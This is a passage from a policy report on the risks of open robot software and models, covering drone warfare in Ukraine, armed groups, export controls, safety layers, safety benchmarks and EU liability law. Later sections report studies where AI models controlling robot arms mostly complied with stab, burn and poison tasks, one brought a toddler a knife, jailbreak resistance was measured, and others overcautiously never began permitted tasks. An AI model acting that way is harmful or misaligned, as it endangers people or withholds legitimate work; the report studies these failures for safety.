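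| Existing defences | Would guards, jamming or controls on explosives stop the attack? |
| Evidence of added risk | Does the autopilot lead to more attacks, or worse ones? |
| Ease of new defences | Could defenders adapt quickly and cheaply? |
| Uncertainty | Which of these answers are guesses? |

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year with shop-bought drones, 20% succeed, and each success injures two people, for a total of 40 injuries. If a free autopilot then raises the attempts to 110 and the success rate to 22%, the total rises to about 48, so the release adds about eight injuries. If every attacker switched to the new autopilot, counting all injuries from attacks that used it would wrongly attribute all 48 to the release.

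The test can miss the combined effect of many releases. If ten teams each publish a small improvement, each release adds little to what was already public, but the ten together may add a lot. Somebody therefore has to review the total from time to time.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

The best-documented cases involve drones, and many come from the war in Ukraine. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a racing drone whose pilot wears goggles that show its camera feed. Soldiers add explosives and use it as a guided missile. According to CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal from the US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center, such drones typically cost less than $500 to assemble, mostly from Chinese parts.

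A Swedish master sergeant, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, says that an overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides rely on open-source software such as Betaflight and ExpressLRS. Betaflight controls the motors and sensors, and ExpressLRS carries the pilot's commands by radio. Hobbyists developed both for peacetime flying.

Access to the source code let one Russian group rewrite the radio software to use more frequencies and resist Ukrainian jamming. The group released updates every month or even every two weeks as reports came in from the front. The Swedish author counted at least 25 modified Russian versions, about four of which received regular updates in 2025. Some changes also endangered the users. One kept the motors running when the signal failed but also stopped pilots from switching them off, and some people got hurt.

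Soldiers also modify closed drones. Both sides use large numbers of Mavics, camera drones from the Chinese company DJI, and alter them on an industrial scale to stop them broadcasting their identity and location. A Mavic costs less than $2,500, about a tenth as much as a comparable military drone. It can drop grenades using an attachment that requires no change to the drone.

State money made the largest difference to the number of drones. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, which at $500 each would cost $2.25 billion. Governments with that much money could have paid for flight software if Betaflight hadn't existed, though they would probably have started later and adapted to jamming more slowly. Righetti and Boulanin, who worry about openness, agree that affordable commercial drones were "certainly the main enabling factor" in Ukraine, and that open software, open hardware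 and 3D printing also helped.

It is also hard to call all of this misuse. Ukraine uses Betaflight to defend itself against Russia, which uses the same code in its attacks, and the developers can't publish the code for only one side.

### Open vision models and closed combat data

Openness has probably done more to help the drones recognise targets. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian engineers save time and money by starting from open-source computer-vision software. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) describes how they then retrain publicly available models on their own combat data.

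Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, but a drone that can steer itself over the last stretch to its target doesn't need the link. According to CSIS, self-steering raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of about seven. Pilots can learn to use the automatic functions in as little as half an hour.

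Ukraine keeps the finished software closed and encrypted. Its engineers told CSIS that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce. Open models gave them an inexpensive starting point, and the private data and encryption help them stay ahead. Drones with such software were still rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

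Russia has used similar technology against civilians. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target itself in the final stage of the flight. The drone failed to get round a building and missed the target.

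Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for civilian robots, in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The computer costs several hundred dollars. The Insider doesn't report whether the recognition software came from an open model, so the case shows more about cheap commercial hardware than about published model weights.

### Operation Spider's Web

The most famous attack with an open autopilot took place on 1 June 2025. Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, had unsuspecting Russian drivers take them close to several airbases, and launched them at bombers on the ground. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains that ArduPilot, an autopilot popular with hobbyists, kept the drones on course when their remote pilots temporarily lost the signal.

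Ukraine said its drone attack damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. The American estimate was that about 20 were hit and 10 of those destroyed, according to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025). Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," in a comment quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

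Withdrawing ArduPilot would almost certainly not have prevented the attack. PX4, another open autopilot, does much the same job, and a state security service with 18 months to prepare could have bought or written its own. The smuggling was harder, and robotics repositories contain no instructions for that.

Chatham House warns, correctly, that versions of all the technology are available to non-state groups. A free autopilot replaces work these groups might not be able to pay for, but they would still need to obtain explosives and keep their preparations secret.

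### Armed groups and lone attackers

Armed groups have relied mostly on shops and friendly governments for their drones. Rassler (2018) traced the Islamic State's suppliers in *The Islamic State and Drones* and found that the group bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. It added a simple bomb release to ordinary quadcopters, and in spring 2017 it was carrying out from 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. The changes Rassler describes were mostly mechanical and needed no source code.

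Software mattered more for getting around restrictions. The coalition fighting the group tried to impose a no-fly zone for commercial drones over Mosul. The group reportedly evaded it, partly by adjusting software, although Rassler wasn't sure how well this worked. Righetti and Boulanin say that armed groups have used open ground-control software for the same purpose.

A drone built around open flight software has only the limits its builder chooses to add, which is perhaps the clearest advantage that openness gives people who want to do harm. But a closed manufacturer can also loosen its limits. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its built-in no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

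*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) lists 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9% of them, including 431 by the Houthis in Yemen. These ties make state support likely in many of the attacks, though they don't prove that Iran supplied each drone. About half of the attacks were aimed at military targets. The recorded deaths total 494, at least 200 of them from two attacks that also involved missiles. Haugstvedt's statistics don't separate drones by software, so they can't show how many attacks depended on open code.

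Governments give a similar account of where armed groups get their drones. The UN counter-terrorism office's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) concludes that these groups mainly use commercial sources. The routes governments reported most often were buying, smuggling, and illegal manufacture or modification. Only 21 governments answered the questions about routes, and some may not know how a group got its drones.

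New groups do not follow a standard path, however. ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East* looked at five groups and found that each had developed its drones differently, depending on its aims and supplies. A release might help a group that has no government sponsor even if it adds nothing for a group that has one.

People acting alone depend even more on what they can buy in shops. In 2019 an American used a DJI drone to drop homemade bombs on his ex-girlfriend's house. *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) describes several more recent plots, most of which failed. One man pleaded guilty to planning to fly explosives into a Tennessee power station, and Belgian police stopped a plot against the prime minister in which suspects were 3D-printing parts.

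Supporters of the Islamic State have also published step-by-step manuals on arming drones since April 2024. Instructions written for attackers almost certainly help them more than a university's flight-control code does. Dass recommends stricter laws on buying drones, and records that let police trace the user. These measures suit shop-bought drones better than home-built ones, but most of the plotters had shop-bought drones.

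### Military ROS and guns on the ground

The US military uses a version of ROS called ROS-M, which Righetti and Boulanin cite as an example of open robotics reaching armed forces. An army might use it in a robot that clears mines or one that carries a gun.

The marginal effect is probably to save time and money. American forces had been developing their own common standard for unmanned vehicles, JAUS, since the late 1990s, so they would have had a way to connect their robots even if ROS had stayed private. ROS gave them a much larger collection of ready-made packages and many engineers who already knew how to use it. A small armed group would gain a larger share of its capability from the same free packages, but it would also have to build or buy a vehicle to run them on.

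Ukraine has already used armed ground robots in combat. In December 2024, it attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the vehicles carried machine guns. CSIS notes that people steered all the vehicles by remote control, and that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to make ground vehicles drive themselves. Software has much more trouble with obstacles on the ground than with open sky.

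### Weapons on legged robots

Reports about Unitree's customers after the 2022 pledge show that several armies have put rifles or rocket launchers on four-legged robots in exercises. Civilians have done similar things. A video that spread widely in 2022 shows a robot dog in Russia firing a submachine gun and struggling to stay steady under the recoil. In 2024 the American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420, for uses such as clearing snow and managing wildfires. Flamethrowers are legal in most American states.

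These examples show that arming a legged robot is easy, but they provide much less evidence of how useful the weapon would be in a fight or a crime. An attacker who only wants to move a gun across flat ground can use wheels, which cost less and handle recoil better.

In most of these cases, somebody attached a weapon to a commercial robot that could already walk. Open robotics contributed much earlier, through work such as Katz's published motor design, which helped make robot dogs cheap. If that counts as marginal risk, so does nearly everything that lowers the price of a robot, including competition between closed manufacturers.

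Open walking software could in future give more direct help to people who want to do harm. An outsider can already use RoboVerse's instructions to train a new gait for the G1, and the same approach could teach a robot to keep its balance under recoil or an awkward load. A manufacturer's own controller may do this well enough, in which case the open one adds little. Researchers could test this by comparing the two controllers on the same robot, using a harmless weight and a mechanical kick to simulate the load and recoil.

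### Are general models "misuse-ready"?

Righetti and Boulanin warn that general robot models are becoming "misuse-ready" because adapting them takes so little work. At two minutes each, recording 100 demonstrations to fine-tune a VLA would take less than three and a half hours.

However, the examples of harmful or military use in their paper involve drones, middleware and language models, not VLAs. The drones in Ukraine use small vision models that run quickly on cheap chips. A large VLA that moves a pair of arms would be a poor replacement for these models.

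A malicious owner can also simply steer the robot by remote control. People already do this to record demonstrations, and a person handles a locked door or a suspicious neighbour much better than today's models. An open VLA therefore helps such an owner most when remote control is impractical, because someone is jamming the signal or because one person wants to run many robots at once. Jamming is why automatic steering became so valuable in Ukraine.

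Today's models would often fail if an attacker used them. In RoboColosseum's blind tests, models without demonstrations of the task completed about 31% of attempts at the easier tasks and almost none at the hardest. If a plan has three steps and each works 31% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. With fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 reached 94% on its best robot, and at that rate the same plan would work about 83% of the time. But those demonstrations came from the same kind of set-up as the test, and an attacker can't easily record demonstrations in the building he plans to enter.

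A low success rate protects people only if attackers lose a lot when they fail. Armies kept buying FPV drones when four out of five missed, because each drone was cheap and its pilot was far away. A burglar whose $16,000 humanoid gets stuck during a break-in loses the robot and leaves evidence for the police. This protection will weaken as robots get cheaper and more reliable. A model published in 2026 can also become more capable as other people improve the methods for fine-tuning it.

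Closed models can also be misused. Researchers have made robots controlled by language models obey harmful commands, using methods that worked on both closed and open systems. Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that anyone comparing an open release with a closed one should check how well the closed model's safeguards work before assuming that it is safer. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer only if it detects the misuse, which is hard to do from a stream of joint angles.

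Researchers could directly test how much open robot models help people who want to do harm. Biosecurity researchers have run similar tests, comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies, which found no significant increase in access to the information needed for an attack. For robots, researchers could give teams of equal skill a harmless stand-in for an attack, such as delivering a marked box to a particular room in an unfamiliar building. Some teams would get an open VLA, some a hosted model, and some only a remote control. Comparing the groups' time, cost and success would give a fair estimate of what the open weights add.

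### What export controls can reach

The export controls that Palma points to mostly don't apply to open releases. The US Export Administration Regulations exclude published software and technical information that anyone may use and pass on. They also generally exclude the results of basic and applied research that the researchers intend to publish. The European Union similarly exempts software in the public domain and basic scientific research.

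A company may need a licence to email unpublished, controlled source code to a foreign customer. An American laboratory may also need one to show such code to a foreign colleague in the same room, because the rules treat this as an export to the colleague's country. The same code can stop needing a licence once its owner puts it on a public website.

The US government applied this distinction to AI in January 2025, when it announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. It dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The government had exempted published weights because a licence can't stop a foreign buyer from downloading a public file. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that open weights may also weaken controls on computer chips. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power than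 training one, so a country that can't buy enough chips to train a model can fine-tune a published one instead.

The exemption for published work has at least one exception relevant to physical machines. American rules still cover files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. A government could write a similar exception for robot parts such as weapon mounts. It would be much harder to write one for a walking controller, because armed and unarmed robots can use the same file.

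The exemption also creates an awkward incentive, because it depends on people being free to pass the material on. If a developer shares sensitive code only with approved users and forbids them to redistribute it, as some identity-check proposals would require, the code may no longer count as published. The cautious developer could then have to consider export licences that a careless one, who uploads everything, can ignore. For most robot software this would mean extra checks rather than a refusal, because only certain items, destinations and users need a licence. Even so, a small laboratory without a lawyer might reasonably choose to publish the code openly instead.

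Export controls are easier to enforce on hardware, because someone has to ship it. International lists cover drones based on features such as how long they can fly and how well they handle wind, and governments can also block shipments of ordinary goods to forbidden buyers. The goods often get through anyway. Ukrainian intelligence found that a new Russian cruise missile contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer made in March 2025, years after Western countries had restricted such exports. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the computers in Russia and can't track each one once resellers have it. China has banned sales of important drone components to Ukraine, which still builds most of its FPV drones from Chinese parts.

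The controls still have some use, because smuggling raises prices and causes delays, and a cruise missile programme needs a steady supply. They work best on expensive machines with few makers and worst on a pocket-sized module that costs a few hundred dollars.

The law can also restrict what developers do after they publish. An American engineer may need a licence to help a foreign army fit a weapon to a robot, even if all of the robot's code is public.

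## Who prevents accidents, and who is liable?

A robot can also injure someone by accident. An arm that has learned to put cups in a rack may swing into a person who leans over to pick one up. How badly the person is hurt depends mostly on the robot's body and safety equipment. Openness affects who can change that equipment, who can test the model and whom the injured person can sue.

### Four layers of protection

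The simplest protection is a robot that can't hit hard. A moving part has kinetic energy ½*mv*², where *m* is its effective mass and *v* is its speed. Two kilograms of arm moving at 0.25 metres per second carry about 0.06 joules, while ten kilograms moving at 1 metre per second carry 5 joules, 80 times as much. Manufacturers can use weak motors or have the controller limit force and speed. Many arms designed to work beside people also measure the force on their joints and stop when they touch something.

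A certified stop function adds protection that doesn't depend on the AI. Someone presses a red button, or a laser scanner detects a person, and a separate safety circuit halts the robot. Standards for industrial robots commonly require such a function to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. It must also act in time. Leaving out safety margins, the person must still be at least this far away when the system first detects them:

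*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's walking speed, which engineers usually take to be 1.6 metres per second, and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed. The system takes *t*ᵣ seconds to react, and the robot then takes *t*ₛ seconds and a distance *d* to stop. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With a scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the required separation is about 0.9 metres. With an AI model that takes a second to react, it is 3.2 metres, which many laboratories don't have. A humanoid that suddenly loses power can also fall on the person the stop is meant to protect.

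A program can also check each planned movement against a model of the robot and its surroundings before the motors carry it out. It blocks any movement that would hit the table or leave the permitted area, but it can't protect a hand that the sensors haven't detected.

Finally, the AI model can refuse an unsafe instruction. This is the only layer that takes account of what objects are for, which matters because an arm that moves slowly and gently and hits nothing can still hand a toddler a knife.

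Changing the robot or the model affects these layers differently.

| Layer | Owner rebuilds the arm | Owner fine-tunes the model | Owner moves the model to a stronger robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits | Need new measurements | Still work | Depend on the new robot, and may allow harder blows |
| Certified stop | Certificate may no longer apply | Still works | Depends on the new robot |
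| Movement check | Needs the new dimensions | Still works if it is a separate program | Needs a model of the new body |
| Refusal of unsafe instructions | Remains, but may misjudge the new arm | May weaken or disappear | Remains, but may misjudge the new robot's strength |

Fine-tuning a robot's model does not change the robot's physical protections, which is a good reason to keep safeguards outside the model. Researchers have found that even harmless training examples can weaken a language model's refusals. Rebuilding the hardware is riskier for the physical protections. If the owner of a 3D-printed arm fits stronger motors, the old force measurements no longer apply. A hobby arm like the SO-101 usually has no certified emergency stop, so its owner stops it by unplugging it.

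### Google DeepMind's safety tests

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but together they stop most accidents. Most of its published tests concern the model's judgement. The second version of its ASIMOV benchmark, released with Gemini Robotics 1.5 in 2025, uses records of real injuries. It tests whether models recognise dangers and their severity, and includes videos and tasks with physical limits.

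ASIMOV-Agentic, which followed in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, tests a planning model that sends instructions to a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. For example, a planner that can't tell whether a bottle contains water or bleach should ask before pouring.

Google reports that ER 2, its planning model, did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. Google shows those results in a chart, gives no scores in the text of its announcement, and leaves the ASIMOV-Agentic results to a separate technical report. A laboratory needs to know how often the model will fail to notice someone, as well as how it ranks against other models.

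Google says that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada describes stopping when someone gets too close as a key requirement of standards for robots that work alongside people. But those standards also require evidence that the stop is reliable. Google DeepMind says on its page about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 that its detection of people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and it doesn't claim certification in its announcements of ER 2.

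If ten people approach a robot each day, a model that detects 99% of them misses one about every ten days. By comparison, a safety circuit that fails once in a million hours would run for more than a century between failures.

This is a good reason for ER 2's terms to ban safety-critical uses. Google DeepMind applies the ban wherever safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably hurt someone or damage property. If read strictly, the ban could rule out much of the work near people that the company tests the model for.

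### What the open releases document

Developers of open models usually write less about safety than developers of proprietary ones. Physical Intelligence's repository for π0.5 mostly explains how to install, fine-tune and run the model, and its plainest warning is that the model may not work on the user's robot. In its model cards for GR00T, Nvidia calls trustworthy AI a shared responsibility and tells developers to make sure the model suits their industry and use. LeRobot has a safeguard that limits how far a joint can move in one command, but the user has to turn it on.

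Google DeepMind's documents are better on this point because they list the risks the company considered and the extra safety layers a user needs. But the on-device model's card omits the collision rates Google DeepMind measured. A laboratory can run π0.5 and count the collisions itself, but without trusted-tester access to the on-device model, it has to rely on what Google DeepMind reports.

### Running safety tests on both kinds of model

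Anyone can download Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic test, so outsiders can run it on ER 2 through Google's interface, or on an open planner using their own computers. They can't test the closed VLAs unless they are partners. They also can't run the test on π0.5 alone, because it outputs movements rather than decisions about which instructions to refuse. They would have to add a planner to direct it, and the score would mostly reflect the planner.

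EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that a newer test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, is open source too. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks. Even with resistance this high, if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

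Other researchers have run the same safety tests on open and closed planners. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid with three hosted models and Qwen3 8B, a small open-weights model that ran on one consumer graphics card. All four models received the same safety documents, tools and instructions. A depth camera measured how close people were, and beacons around a mat showed whether the robot had left its permitted area. The hosted models were small and older, so the results don't show how today's best models compare, but another laboratory could copy the method.

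Tests of newer models are not reassuring. In September 2026 a group called Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the open VLA MolmoAct2 control of pairs of real robot arms, and repeatedly asked them to do five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused on safety grounds in 22 of 300 trials. Twenty of these refusals came from one model on one task, which it refused every time if Robocurve divided the trials equally. The other 280 trials produced two refusals.

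A model that answers well in writing may still behave badly when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot in it, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to expose failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real home, but they are still a strong reason to distrust safety scores based only on written questions.

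A model can also be too cautious to be useful. *LEASH* (2026) tested four leading closed models on moving a cleaver around a person's hand and passing someone a small knife. None completed either task safely on the real robot, and in many trials the model never began the necessary movement. In simulation, though, two of these models rarely declined tasks involving people.

*LEASH* proposes putting three safety checks in the software that connects the model to the robot, so the same checks could work with an open or closed model. The checks work less well when a planner hands a long task to a VLA, as ER 2 is meant to do, because the planner then has fewer chances to intervene. Fast physical protection therefore remains necessary.

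### Ryan Calo's case for limited immunity

Testing can reduce accidents but won't prevent them all, so someone has to pay for the damage the rest cause. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) worried that fear of liability would stop American companies from building open robots.

Calo called a robot "open" if it had no fixed purpose, ran anyone's software and accepted new parts, even if a company owned the design. Unitree's G1 nearly meets this definition, although its own controller is closed. Calo's example of a closed robot was the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

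Calo argued that open robots would improve faster, as personal computers had. People bought early computers partly for what they might do later. Outsiders wrote new programs, which attracted more buyers, who attracted more programmers. A company that sells a single-purpose robot has to think of every use itself. Sony ran into this problem with AIBO, its robot dog, when owners got round its controls to share new behaviours. Sony angered them by demanding that a fan site take the programs down.

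But an open robot makes its manufacturer's legal position much worse. A Roomba's manufacturer could have foreseen that it might hurt a pet while vacuuming, but if the owner has altered it to act out a video game in traffic, the manufacturer can blame an accident on the alteration. A manufacturer that invites people to alter its robot can't easily use this defence. It also can't foresee every program, and after an accident it may be impossible to tell whether the robot, the operating system or an application was at fault.

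Computer companies avoided a similar problem because American courts generally wouldn't let customers sue over work or money lost when software failed, but that protection doesn't cover physical injury. Calo also expected the first owners to include many elderly and disabled people, who would have a jury's sympathy, and the manufacturers to have enough money to be worth suing. One or more well-known cases might then push almost every serious company towards closed robots.

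Calo proposed that Congress protect manufacturers of open robots from claims over how owners used the robots, what outside software they ran, and which parts they changed. If yard-work software from another company made a robot break a neighbour's fence, the neighbour couldn't sue the robot's manufacturer. The manufacturer would still be liable for a badly designed robot, or for an accident with its own software on unaltered hardware. Calo rejected complete immunity because it would remove a reason to make robots safe. He modelled his proposal on American laws that already protected gun makers and websites from many claims over what their users did.

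Someone still has to compensate the neighbour, so Calo suggested that owners carry insurance. The price would depend on the robot's strength, mobility and autonomy, what the owner did with it, and whether children lived in the house. He acknowledged that an owner might insure a harmless robot and later install a dangerous part or program without telling the insurer.

### What has happened since 2011

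Calo was right that outsiders would do a great deal with robots they could program, as ROS and the many projects on Unitree's robots show. His prediction about liability has been less accurate. Congress never passed the immunity he proposed, yet companies sell programmable humanoids and publish models for them. When companies explain why they keep models closed, they cite testing, data and money more often than lawsuits.

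Still, the prediction hasn't had a fair test. Most open robots have gone to laboratories and enthusiasts, who know the risks and rarely sue. As Calo feared, the robots that millions of families own are mostly vacuum cleaners and other single-purpose machines, but general-purpose robots also worked too badly to sell. No landmark case appears to have decided who pays when outside software makes an open robot hurt someone. The first such case could quickly change how companies behave.

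Companies have tried to limit their liability with contracts. Google DeepMind tells people who want to try its models that they are responsible for using them safely. These terms may help against a customer's claim, but an injured visitor never agreed to them.

Insurance has not developed as Calo proposed either. The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots in 2017, but the EU never adopted a general requirement.

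### Product liability in the EU

The EU has chosen almost the reverse of Calo's plan, which would have protected commercial manufacturers of open robots but not necessarily software developers. The new Product Liability Directive protects volunteers who write open software and makes commercial manufacturers liable. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

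An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive counts software as a product, whether a company installs it on a robot or runs it on a server. It also covers the digital files that control a 3D printer or machine tool. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

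The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a gripper driver this way isn't liable under it, but a company that sells a robot containing the driver is liable if the driver is defective.

It is much less clear whether the exemption covers π0.5. Physical Intelligence gives the model away but sells a hosted service for its newer models, so a court might consider the release part of its business. In addition, one copy of the weights comes with the Gemma licence, which forbids certain uses, and software with such limits may not count as free and open source.

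### Machinery and AI rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks before selling it. An outside body must check certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. A VLA that only moves the arm isn't one of these components, but a self-learning person detector that triggers the safety stop could be.

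The regulation also treats someone who alters a machine as its manufacturer if the change was not planned by the original manufacturer, makes the machine more dangerous and requires significant new protective measures. The change can be digital, so a new control policy could qualify. Hobbyists who alter a machine for their own use are exempt.

The AI Act generally doesn't apply to free and open-source AI systems, unless someone markets them or puts them into service for a purpose that the act prohibits, treats as high-risk or subjects to disclosure rules. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must sign an agreement to share information with the system's provider, but the act exempts most suppliers of open-source components. The company that sells the finished high-risk system has the same duties under the act even if every component is open.

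Developers of open general-purpose models also have fewer documentation duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" under the act. The European Commission's guidance on these models focuses on those that generate language, images or video, so the category probably doesn't include a robot model like π0.5. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk AI in products until August 2028, and to regulate machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation.

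### A visitor's broken wrist

Suppose a university in the EU buys a new robot arm in 2027, fine-tunes π0.5 to hand out cups and demonstrates it at an open day. The arm swings into a visitor and breaks her wrist, which costs her €40,000 in treatment and lost wages. Who pays depends largely on what went wrong.

| Cause | Who probably pays |
|---|---|
| The arm's safety stop failed in normal use | The arm's manufacturer |
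| The university switched off the scanner or raised the speed limit | The university |
| The policy moved unexpectedly, and the university had no other way to protect visitors | The university, and perhaps Physical Intelligence |

If the safety stop was defective, the visitor can claim the full €40,000 from the arm's manufacturer, even if the university was careless too. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of the money from the university.

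If the arm worked as its manufacturer intended, her best claim is probably against the university under national negligence law. She could argue that it should have kept visitors behind a barrier. The university might also count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive because it altered the robot, but only if it supplied the robot or put it into service as part of a commercial activity. A free open day probably doesn't count as commercial activity, but a paid demonstration for a company might.

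The university could have duties under the Machinery Regulation in either case. Manufacturers often sell industrial arms as incomplete machines, and whoever adds the gripper and control system has to assess the finished machine's risks, even if only they will use it. The regulation exempts machines specially designed and built for temporary research in a laboratory, but an ordinary arm at a public event would probably not qualify. The AI Act also exempts AI made solely for research, though a public demonstration might fall outside that exemption.

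A claim against Physical Intelligence would be difficult. The visitor would have to show that the release was commercial and that the model was defective when the company published it. The company could reply that it had warned users, and that the fault came from the university's fine-tuning. Because the weights are public, the visitor's expert could run the original and fine-tuned models on the same recordings to see which one produces the dangerous movement.

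If the university had paid for a hosted model instead, the open-source exemption wouldn't apply, and the company's terms couldn't take away the visitor's rights under the directive. She would therefore have a stronger claim against the developer, but her expert would need the company's cooperation or a court order to examine the version that moved the arm that day.
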